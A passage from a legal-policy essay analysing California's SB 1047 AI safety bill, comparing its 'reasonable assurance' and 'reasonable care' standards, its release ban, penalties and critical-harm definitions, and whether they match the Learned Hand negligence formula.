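| (a)(8) | Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures to prevent such risks | Conduct |
| (b)(1) | Assess whether the model is "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm | Conduct |
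| (b)(2) | Record the tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the tests, as and when reasonably possible | Conduct |
| (b)(3) | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm | Conduct |
| (b)(4) | Take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people can trace the model's actions and resulting harms back to it | Conduct |
| (c) | Not use or release the model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm | The model |

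Clause (a)(3) refers to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" as though it already existed, but no other clause creates it in those words. Clause (a)(8) comes close, and a court would probably have read the two together as creating a general duty of care in building the model.

The final bill also required the protocol to include a testing procedure "that takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. This requirement was weaker than the one in the June text. *Guide to SB 1047*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, says the tests had to "establish that the level of such risks is not unreasonable", which is closer to the June requirement. Under the final wording, a careful test with an inconclusive result would satisfy (a)(3), and the developer would then have to consider whether (c) allowed a release.

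The testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Safeguards should presumably count heavily when users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, and much less when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone with the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

A developer that found under (b)(1) that its model was capable of enabling a critical harm could still release it if the developer took reasonable care over safeguards under (b)(3) and the remaining risk was not unreasonable under (c).

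Some of the duties did not depend on reasonable care. A developer could decide, within limits, what its protocol promised, but it had to "ensure" that it implemented the protocol as written. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. By contrast, the April duty to implement all covered guidance had become a duty to consider best practice and guidance from NIST and other bodies.

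The care duties and the ban extended to "covered model derivatives", such as copies and versions that others had fine-tuned. The definition appears to contain a mistake. It includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that someone would use to remove a model's safeguards. The June committee text had no such condition. This may not have mattered much, because a developer that released a model anyone could cheaply turn into a weapon might still have "materially enabled" the harm.

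### The release ban

A developer might test its model thoroughly by the best available methods, find nothing alarming and release it. If outside researchers show a month later that the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the developer has met the duties about conduct but may have violated the ban in (c). A developer that does no testing violates those duties, but it does not violate the ban if its model turns out to be harmless.

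Whether the first developer broke the rule depends on how one reads the words "if there is an unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, summarises the rule as applying if unreasonable risks "are found", which would clear the first developer, but the text does not contain that condition. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had prohibited the release or use of models that "pose an unreasonable risk", and did not mention whether the developer knew of the risk.

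The committee's description is closer to the wording. However, the probability of harm depends on the evidence used to estimate it, and the bill did not specify which evidence a court should use. If a court considered only what a careful developer could have known on the day of release, the first developer would probably win, and the ban would add little to the duty of care. If the court also considered what the researchers discovered later, the ban would resemble strict liability for releasing a dangerous model. In either case, the first developer would have to act once the researchers told it what they had found, because the ban covered making a model available, not only launching it.

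The final text's ban was narrower than the committee's in one respect. It applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model *will* cause a critical harm, rather than that it *can*. A model might be able to help with a chemical weapon but be very unlikely to, because few people want one and the safeguards stop most of those who do. The capability alone might have been enough to keep such a model off the market under the committee's wording, but under the final wording the developer could rely on the low probability that anyone would succeed in using it that way.

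### Critical harm

The early versions defined a critical harm by pointing to the definition of hazardous capability, which in turn listed the harms. The committee removed the detour. In the final text, a critical harm was any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
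- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if its conduct causes death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human;
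- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the $500 million was to rise with inflation from 2026.

A large loss alone did not satisfy the third item. A model that ran with little supervision and stole $600 million from bank accounts would count, because theft requires intent, but the same model would not count if it lost $600 million of its owner's money on bad but lawful trades. The April version of this item covered any Penal Code violation that did $500 million of damage, and it did not mention casualties.

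The final text also excluded three kinds of harm. One was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. For example, the exclusion would apply if a user poisoned a reservoir with a method that a model had repeated from a library book. It probably did not cover a method that only a trained virologist could piece together from dozens of specialist papers, even if the papers were all public.

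This exclusion replaced a broader one. The early versions counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee objected that this might excuse the maker of an autonomous robot that stabbed people, since the maker could just as easily have stabbed them without the robot. The committee limited the exclusion to publicly accessible information, but pointed out that the information might have come from another advanced AI. The final text addressed that problem by specifying sources "other than a covered model."

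The second exclusion covered harms caused by a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to do harm. For example, a developer would not be responsible for an attack if criminals had used its model to translate the menus of a hacking tool that worked just as well without it. The third exclusion covered harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. Since this list includes "storage", a developer could not use the exclusion simply because thieves had taken the model from its servers.

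### Penalties, damages and injunctions

Section 22606(a) allowed the attorney general to sue for a violation. The developer could have to pay a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. Early versions based the penalty on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For a model just above the main $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A first penalty could reach $500 million, the smallest amount of damage on the critical harm list, only if training had used at least $5 billion of computing power.

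The attorney general could seek the penalty only for violations from 2026 onward that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so if a developer ignored its protocol and one person was injured as a result, the attorney general could seek the full 10%.

The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and legal costs. The section set no separate condition for damages, but because damages compensate for a loss, in practice someone would need to have suffered one. The June 5 text had provided for damages to "persons aggrieved", but the final text did not specify who would receive them. Injured people could still bring their own ordinary negligence claims, because the bill preserved existing rights and remedies. Developers could not use contracts to shift their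 liability under the bill to customers.

A court could grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, even if no harm had occurred. The June 5 text had the reverse arrangement. Under that text, the attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation from 2026 onward, but a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the new limit on penalties to concerns about "premature enforcement". The final arrangement makes more sense for a law about prevention, because an injunction can require a developer to fix a problem before anyone gets hurt. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, gives the example of a court ordering a developer to repair an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable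 risk before selling further access to its model.

If the computer worm in the earlier example had stayed inside the company's leaky containment, nobody could have sued for damages. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to repair the containment, if the model was a covered one and the poor containment violated the bill. To collect a penalty as well, the attorney general would have had to show that the violation posed an imminent threat to public safety.

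## Did replacing assurance with care weaken SB 1047?

The amendments Wiener announced on August 15 changed the standard developers had to meet and limited when the state could fine them. These changes affect different developers, though people on both sides often treated them as a single concession. The new standard mattered most to developers that had tested a model carefully and still could not tell whether it was safe, while the limit on fines mattered most to those that had not tested properly.

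### Did assurance demand the impossible?

According to TIME, the pushback against the bill centred on the requirement for reasonable assurance. Critics often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech who opposed the bill called this "virtually impossible". *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that nobody could be that confident, because it is hard to find out everything a frontier model can do. But when the Caltech researchers released their letter, the bill's definition of reasonable assurance already made clear that certainty was not required.

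That answers the claim about certainty, but not the more modest objection that the tests needed to justify even reasonable assurance might not exist yet. House Science Committee Democrats came close to making this objection in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said the evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped.

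The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made a different complaint in a letter to Wiener on August 2. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, quoted the bill's disclaimer that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and objected that the bill gave no guidance on what the term did mean. Courts might settle the meaning over time, but he expected the doubt to discourage developers until then. He also thought a law this vague might be unconstitutional, particularly because it carried criminal penalties.

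Ramaswamy had a point, but it is hard to argue both that nobody can tell what reasonable assurance requires and that it is impossible to give, since the second claim depends on knowing what it requires.

The criminal penalties made "reasonable assurance" sound more alarming than it was. Developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings replies that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. Ramaswamy had the more practical worry that lawyers would tell startups to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

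### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more influence on the amendments than most other critics of the bill. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators changed it substantially. The company agreed that the private sector had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state seek large penalties because a developer's tests did not give reasonable assurance, even if no harm had occurred.

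Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but best practice in AI safety was still a matter of original research. Its own leaders, for example, had spent months drafting the industry's first policy of this kind, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Officials with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about which precautions work.

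The company proposed deterrence instead. Anyone training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model. The quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

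Anthropic justified developers' liability by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer has no realistic way to stop him, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic argued that developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

Reasonable care suits deterrence better than reasonable assurance because courts are used to judging it after an accident, when the facts are available, but Anthropic's letter did not ask legislators to replace "assurance" with "care" throughout the bill. The letter also suggested that honest sceptics about catastrophic risk should like Anthropic's plan, since they could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This is a weak argument for a public safety law because most of the peril would fall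 on other people.

By August 21, Anthropic (2024) believed that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol, but still worried that the attorney general could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred. He also noted that auditors would have to check compliance with all the bill's requirements, including "reasonable care". Auditors would therefore judge a developer's care every year, whether or not there had been an accident.

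### Reactions to the amendments

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the new wording in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He also wrote that "reasonable care" made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk, and that it was the most common standard in tort law. This explanation makes sense only if a developer that had done its best could still have failed the old standard, so the sponsors evidently thought the change had some effect.

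Some opponents thought the amendments that replaced assurance with care had almost no effect. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). His complaint was about who benefited, since he thought the amendments might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for academics and open-source developers. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing", as SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported. That is hard to reconcile with his own firm's letter two weeks earlier, in which Ramaswamy asked Wiener to reconsider three things that the amendments then changed: they dropped the phrase he had called vague, removed the perjury penalty, and limited the shutdown requirement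 to models under the developer's control.

Others thought the new phrase was no clearer than the old one. Dane Grace, a manager at the security company Brinqa, asked SC Media who would evaluate reasonable care. The auditor would, and then a court if the attorney general sued. AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* describes reasonableness standards as "notoriously tricky to define". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. It also repeated a complaint that developers cannot certify outcomes, which eight of California's members of Congress had made in a letter on August 15, the day Wiener announced the amendments. That complaint fits the old bill better than the new one.

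A third group thought the sponsors had made a real concession. Brookings judged that reasonable assurance had probably required more care and more confidence, but that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. It expected the change to reduce rigour in safety and increase legal certainty. The precedents concern barges and railways, so the gain in certainty may be smaller than it sounds. The blogger thezvi also called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard", but used the words "huge change" only for the new limit on fines.

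Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, were harsher. In *California SB 1047*, they wrote that lobbying had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They too were concerned mainly with enforcement. They compared the amended bill to a law that would let the state hold an offshore oil company to account for negligent drilling only after a spill. A week before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had called the bill "the bare minimum", which suggests they saw little room for concessions of either kind.

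### A developer with inconclusive tests

A hypothetical case shows the difference between the two standards fairly well. A developer has spent $500 million on computing power to train a model and wants to release it. The main worry is that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer hires good biologists and runs the best tests available, including trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work. The model helps the novices with some steps but not others. Half the experts estimate a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model will enable a mass-casualty attack, and the other half estimate one in a thousand. Everyone agrees that the first risk would be acceptable, that the second would not, and that no better test exists.

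A protocol that allowed release on these results could hardly have given the reasonable assurance that the bill required before August 15, even though no other company could have tested the model better. The bill did not require certainty, but that would not help this developer much, because its problem is conflicting evidence, not just a lack of certainty.

The developer could still have released something, either by waiting for better tests or by restricting the model to vetted users until even the pessimists lowered their estimate. A developer that wanted to publish the model's weights would have had fewer options. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

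Under the August wording, the developer's tests meet the standard because it took reasonable care over them. But it also had to take reasonable care over safeguards, including deciding what to do about a doubtful result. A builder who inspects a wall as thoroughly as he can, and still cannot tell whether it holds up the house, should not knock it down. A court might well have decided that a careful developer would have delayed the release or started with a small group of users.

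The developer would have had better arguments against delay than before, though. It could have said that waiting was expensive and kept a useful product from the public, since reasonable care, as thezvi points out, balances costs against benefits. It could also have shown that its competitors released models on similar evidence. Neither argument makes inconclusive tests any more conclusive, so neither would have done much to establish reasonable assurance. (Cost might still have entered through the word "unreasonable", which appeared in both versions.)

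The change also affected who bore the uncertainty. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation under either standard, but under the assurance standard the developer's own test results would have been most of the proof. Under the care standard, the state would have had to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which test results alone do not establish. If it could not, the release would have gone ahead and the public would have borne the risk.

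There is a good argument that reasonable assurance and reasonable care differed less than their names suggest. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) discusses the bill as it stood in May, when it already required a protocol to give reasonable assurance. Weil, who preferred strict liability, expected the state to find it "extraordinarily difficult" to prove that a protocol had failed to do so if nobody had yet thought of a better safety strategy. If he was right, courts would have measured assurance against the state of the art, much as they measure care.

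His argument is strongest where every expert thought a model was safe because they had all missed the same flaw. The developer would then have had good grounds for confidence and would probably have met either standard. But a developer with inconclusive tests knows that it doesn't know whether its model is safe, and the state could prove that without inventing a better safety strategy. The bill's definition set no minimum, however, so a court could have read "reasonable assurance" as the most assurance anyone could reasonably get, though no court ever had to decide. On that reading, the two standards are nearly the same, and the August change weakened the bill very little.

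### What the release ban adds

The release ban survived the August amendments, although thezvi told readers that under reasonable care "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". Compliance with the ban depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer that had taken every reasonable step could still have violated it.

Whether the developer in the example would have violated the ban depends on how a court treats disagreement among experts. A court could average their estimates. If one in a million and one in a thousand are equally plausible, the overall chance of an attack is about one in 2,000 per year. If one in a thousand is unreasonable for a mass-casualty attack, one in 2,000 probably is too. Averaging counts the uncertainty as part of the risk, and the ban would then prevent the release.

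A court could instead ask whether the state had shown that the higher estimate was more likely than not to be correct. With the experts evenly split, the state would not have shown this, and the developer could go ahead. This is close to what the U.S. Supreme Court required of OSHA in the Benzene case. The first approach seems closer to what people generally mean by "risk", a chance of harm that they have to judge on incomplete evidence, but the second fits the usual burden of proof in civil cases.

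If courts took the first approach, the ban would have provided much of the protection that reasonable assurance did before, and the change in wording would have mattered less than either side thought. If they took the second, the ban would have given little protection in this example. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters circulated, doesn't help decide between the two approaches, because it defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

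### When could the state have acted?

Before the August amendments, the state could have sought up to $50 million from this developer for a first violation, even if nothing had gone wrong. After the amendments, it could have done so only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general might have argued that releasing a possible weapons assistant is an imminent risk in itself, but that argument would have been weak because half the experts put the danger at one in a million.

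The amended bill would still have let the state ask for an injunction against any violation, but some accounts make the new limits sound tighter than that. Eleveld and Jaisimha wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a model had caused harm, and Brookings wrote that critical harm had to be imminent or to have happened already. Both are roughly right about fines. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* was more accurate, reporting that the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. The amendments even widened the power to seek injunctions, though perhaps not by much in practice. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, California courts already granted injunctions only against wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury.

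The state would also have had to find out about the problem in time. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer had 30 days after release to send the attorney general a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. The developer in the example would have had to put its doubts in writing, but only after release. An employee could have warned the state earlier, and the bill protected staff who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law.

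The two amendments are easier to separate if we imagine the bill with only one of them. The table below compares the careful developer with one that skipped all its tests. In this hypothetical, both have released their models, no harm has occurred or is imminent, and the release ban does not apply.

| Version | Careful developer with inconclusive tests | Developer that skipped the tests |
|---|---|---|
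| Assurance, with early fines (before August 15) | Probably in violation, and could be fined | In violation, and could be fined |
| Care, with early fines (hypothetical) | Not in violation unless the release was itself careless | In violation, and could be fined |
| Assurance, without early fines (hypothetical) | Probably in violation, but faces only an injunction | In violation, but faces only an injunction |
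| Care, without early fines (as passed) | Not in violation unless the release was itself careless | In violation, but faces only an injunction |

Replacing assurance with care helps only careful developers. Once that change is made, removing early fines mainly helps careless developers, which weakens the case for making both changes. Anthropic had objected to early fines because the state might punish companies for missing a standard that nobody yet understood. A duty of care already protects a company that does as well as anyone could, so removing early fines helped such companies less than it would have under the old wording. Removing them still helped somewhat, since an attorney general could misjudge what care requires in a new field.

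The limit on fines looks even more important if developers already owed reasonable care. Brookings argues that they did under existing tort law, and concludes that the bill largely clarified that duty. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that contracts between developers and their users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. But a contract with a user does not bind a stranger injured in an attack, and most victims of a critical harm would be strangers. For them, much of what the bill added was a public official who could enforce the duty before they were hurt, and the August amendments left that official with fewer ways to do so.

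The final bill was arguably milder than Anthropic's proposal on enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act at that stage against a developer that never wrote a protocol or did not follow it. Under the bill as passed, the state could not have fined such a developer before harm occurred. A court could have ordered it to write the protocol and perhaps to pay the state's legal costs, but that would have given developers little reason to write one on time.

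## Do the bills' standards amount to the Learned Hand formula?

No clause of SB 1047 states the Hand formula or requires anyone to multiply a probability by a loss. A court could still have reached the formula indirectly, because the bill required reasonable care, negligence law defines that phrase, and many lawyers think the formula is roughly what negligence means. But scholars dispute that view of negligence, and the bill's wording supports only part of the formula.

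Harvard's *Legal Theory* states the formula in its strongest form, under which a defendant is negligent "if and only if" the burden of precautions (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) times its size (L). A statute that adopted this formula would have to mention all three and make that comparison decisive. SB 1047 contains a good deal about probability and loss but very little about burden.

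### Where B, P and L appear in SB 1047

| Term | Closest words in the final text | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| B, the burden of a precaution | "Reasonable" cybersecurity protections; "appropriate" measures and safeguards; "to the extent reasonably possible" | Whether expense, delay or lost benefits can excuse a developer |
| P, the probability of harm | "Unreasonable risk"; "reasonably capable" | How probable is too probable |
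| L, the loss | "Critical harm", with its thresholds of mass casualties or $500 million | Whether a huge disaster calls for more care than one just over the threshold |

"Unreasonable risk" doesn't fit into one row, because a risk normally combines the chance of a harm with its size, and the word "unreasonable" might include the whole comparison with B.

The cybersecurity clause comes closest to the formula. Under section 22603(a)(1) of the California Legislature's final text, a developer needed reasonable protections against theft and misuse of its model that were "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". A developer whose model could design a pathogen would therefore need better security than one whose model was merely expensive. But the clause sets no point at which the developer could stop adding security. If it has already spent $50 million, another $5 million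 would presumably make theft a little less likely. P and L determine how much that improvement is worth, but the developer must compare that value with B to decide whether to buy it.

SB 1047 did mention cost, but mainly the cost of computing power, which helped determine which models the bill covered and how large a penalty could be. Only one of its safety duties required developers to consider the downside of a precaution. A developer had to be able to shut its models down, and when doing so it had to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital network relied on the model, for example, switching it off might hurt patients. This is the same kind of side effect as the delay to Perry's bus passengers when the driver slows down for pedestrians.

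A developer could cite that clause as evidence that the Legislature understood precautions can do harm, and the attorney general could reply that it shows the Legislature spelled out a precaution's downside when it wanted developers to weigh it.

The annual statement to the attorney general also contained part of the calculation. The developer had to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms its model might reasonably cause, and the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent them. Those are roughly L and P, though the developer could presumably have described them in words rather than numbers. The developer did not have to report the cost of further precautions or the model's benefits.

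SB 1047's civil penalty did not follow the formula's economic logic. In an ordinary negligence case, a careless defendant pays for the loss, so a company that expects to pay saves money by taking every precaution the formula requires. The maximum penalty under the bill depended on the cost of computing power, so it was the same whether a violation caused $1 million of damage or $10 billion. A developer that feared only a maximum penalty of $10 million would not spend $20 million to avoid it. The attorney general could also seek damages, which would depend on the loss.

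### A $20 million precaution

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million a year on monitoring how people use its model. This would reduce the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is half a percent of $500 million, or $2.5 million a year. That is less than the monitoring costs, so under the Hand formula the developer does not have to do it. The same would be true even if monitoring removed the risk completely, because that would save only $5 million a year.

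If the attack would instead kill 1,000 people, the comparison requires a dollar value for preventing a death. At $13 million each, an assumption in the range federal agencies use when they assess safety rules, the loss is $13 billion. The same reduction in risk now saves $65 million a year, so the formula requires the developer to take the precaution.

| Harm | Loss | Expected saving per year | Does the developer owe the precaution? | Reduction in yearly risk needed to break even |
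|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million of damage | $500 million | $2.5 million | No | 4 percentage points |
| 1,000 deaths | $13 billion | $65 million | Yes | About 0.15 percentage points |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | $65 billion | Yes | About 1.5 in a million |

The result for 1,000 deaths does not depend much on the $13 million figure, because the developer would owe the precaution at any value above $4 million per death. The result for property damage depends more on how long the precaution lasts. If a single $20 million payment bought eight years of protection, the precaution would cost $2.5 million a year and just break even, ignoring interest.

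The formula therefore requires fairly little spending to prevent a harm at the bill's dollar threshold and a great deal to prevent a large loss of life. The developer would have to spend $20 million to reduce the yearly risk of a million deaths by 1.5 in a million, although nobody can measure a change that small. All three harms in the table would be critical harms under SB 1047 if the attack was on critical infrastructure and the model either carried it out or gave precise instructions. No clause explicitly requires the developer to spend more to prevent the third than the first.

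### Thresholds and losses

The bill's $500 million threshold determines whether a harm counts as critical. For a harm that passes the threshold, L is the full amount of damage the harm would do, not $500 million.

Suppose a model creates three independent risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure each year: a 2% chance of $100 million of damage, a 0.5% chance of $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance of $20 billion. The expected losses are $2 million, $5 million and $20 million. Only the two larger attacks exceed the $500 million threshold, so the expected loss from critical harms is $25 million a year. If a $20 million precaution would prevent all three attacks, the formula would require the developer to take it. But a developer that used the threshold as L would multiply $500 million by the chance of a critical harm, about 0.6%, get $3 million, and wrongly conclude that it could skip the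 precaution.

A threshold can also exclude large expected losses. A model certain to cause $400 million of damage has an expected loss 80 times that of a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 million, but only the second could reach SB 1047's dollar threshold for critical harm. The developer of the first would still owe ordinary care to the people it might injure, because the bill left existing law in place. The bill also counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks", so a hundred attacks that each did $5 million could together reach the threshold.

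Thresholds also cause a problem for precautions that make a disaster smaller without preventing it. Section 22603(b)(3) required appropriate safeguards "to prevent" a model from causing a critical harm. Suppose a quick response plan would reduce the damage from the largest attack from $20 billion to $2 billion. If the yearly chance of that attack is 0.1%, the plan is worth $18 million a year. But the attack would still be a critical harm, so on a literal reading the plan does not prevent one. Another plan that reduced the damage from a $600 million attack to $450 million would prevent a critical harm by bringing the damage below the threshold, though it would save only $150 million when the attack happened. The Hand formula counts both savings. *Carroll Towing* itself concerned a precaution of this kind, since the bargee could have kept the barge afloat but could not have stopped it breaking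 loose.

A court might well have read "safeguards" broadly enough to include the first plan. The requirement to be able to shut a model down suggests that the Legislature cared about limiting damage as well as preventing it.

SB 53, which California enacted later, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Legislature was listing two ways for an event to be large enough to count, so dividing $1 billion by 50 does not show that it valued a life at $20 million.

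### Do the benefits of release count?

The monitoring in the example costs money but leaves the model just as useful. Other precautions make a model less useful or keep it from the public, and most of their burden may be the benefits that people lose.

On the usual reading of the formula, B includes lost benefits. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (Wright 2003) defines B as the burden of avoiding the conduct, including the loss of its expected benefits. Wright is one of the formula's sharpest critics, so its supporters did not invent this definition to help defendants.

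Including those benefits can change the answer. Suppose the developer can achieve the same reduction in risk by stopping the public from using its model to look for security flaws in software. This costs the developer $20 million a year and costs honest users, who were finding flaws in order to fix them, $200 million a year. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the restriction saves $65 million, which is more than the developer's cost but much less than the total of $220 million. The developer must then impose the restriction only if the court ignores the cost to users. If the attack would kill a million people, the restriction saves $65 billion, and the developer must impose it either way.

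Honest users may lose much less from the restriction if a rival's model can find the same flaws. But attackers could use that model too, so the restriction would also prevent fewer attacks. A developer that cites its rivals when discussing risk should also take them into account when discussing benefits.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence has a major advantage over strict liability because it can count benefits to other people. A developer earns only part of the value that its model creates, but under strict liability it would pay for all the injuries. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to hurt themselves, it would probably make the model refuse too often. If it had to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, it would have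 a reason to better balance the benefits of answering against the risks.

Defenders of strict liability, including Weil, reply that the government can subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not affect decisions like this one, because the developer could take the money and still make its model refuse. His answer seems right for questions about medicine doses, but it is less persuasive for instructions on making a pathogen, where few people lose much if the model refuses too often. The difficult cases are abilities that help both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan suggests that publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, but he says the evidence has not yet settled the general question.

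Under SB 1047, these arguments would have mattered most for the release ban in section 22603(c), which used "unreasonable risk" as its test and did not mention benefits. The bill's opening findings mentioned AI's benefits for medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, but the bill did not list them as something to weigh before a release.

A developer would have had good authority for counting them anyway. The American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts (1934), as quoted by Wright, defined a risk as unreasonable if it is large enough to outweigh "what the law regards as the utility" of someone's conduct or of the way they carry it out. The second Restatement repeated this in 1965. California courts have used similar language about products. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024) quote a 2012 case, *Chavez v. Glock*, which said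 that a seller can be negligent if the foreseeable harm from a product's design outweighs the product's utility.

The attorney general could have replied by quoting the same findings, which refer to recognising AI's benefits "while avoiding the most severe risks". This phrase could mean that benefits count only once a developer has dealt with the severe risks. The notes to the same jury instruction also quote a 1972 case in which the court said that a danger "is unreasonable when it is foreseeable", without mentioning utility. Taken literally, that test would make nearly every release of a frontier model unreasonable, so a court would be unlikely to apply it alone. The developer probably had the better argument, as it did with the federal cases on mowers and bicycles.

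Even so, a large total benefit would not by itself justify a release under the Restatement definition. Suppose a model would produce $10 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm, and a $20 million safeguard would remove $900 million of that harm. Releasing the model is better than not releasing it, but releasing it without the safeguard is careless. The definition covers both comparisons because it refers to the utility of the act and of the particular way of doing it. A court that compared only the totals under (c) would allow the release without the safeguard, and the attorney general would have to rely on the separate duty in (b)(3) to require it.

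The words "what the law regards as" would also help a court decide which benefits to count. For example, no judge would count a ransomware gang's profits from using a model in favour of releasing it.

Counting benefits can produce uncomfortable results when the benefits are very large. If the restriction on finding security flaws would cost honest users $100 billion a year, the developer could keep the feature under the formula, even though the restriction would reduce the yearly chance of a million deaths by one in 200. Some people would accept that result, while others would conclude that the formula is flawed.

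### The dispute over the formula

Posner has argued that the formula efficiently balances the burden of precautions against the cost of injuries, according to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. On this view, spending more on safety than the formula requires wastes money that could do more good elsewhere. In a book quoted by Wright, Posner and the economist William Landes also say that Hand made explicit what had "long been the implicit meaning of negligence". Levmore, a legal scholar, makes the similar but milder claim that the formula "comes close" to stating the dominant principle of tort law, which he says is older than Hand.

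Wright rejects both the history and the economics. He reports that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Wright traces the test to the 1934 Restatement rather than to older cases. Hand helped found the institute that published the Restatement, and his first opinion mentioning the test came four years later.

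Courts rarely cited *Carroll Towing* between 1947 and July 2002, although American law students routinely read it. Wright also counted the citations from that period. Federal appeals courts cited the case 57 times, including 25 times by Posner's court after he joined it. State courts cited it 49 times, including at most twice in California.

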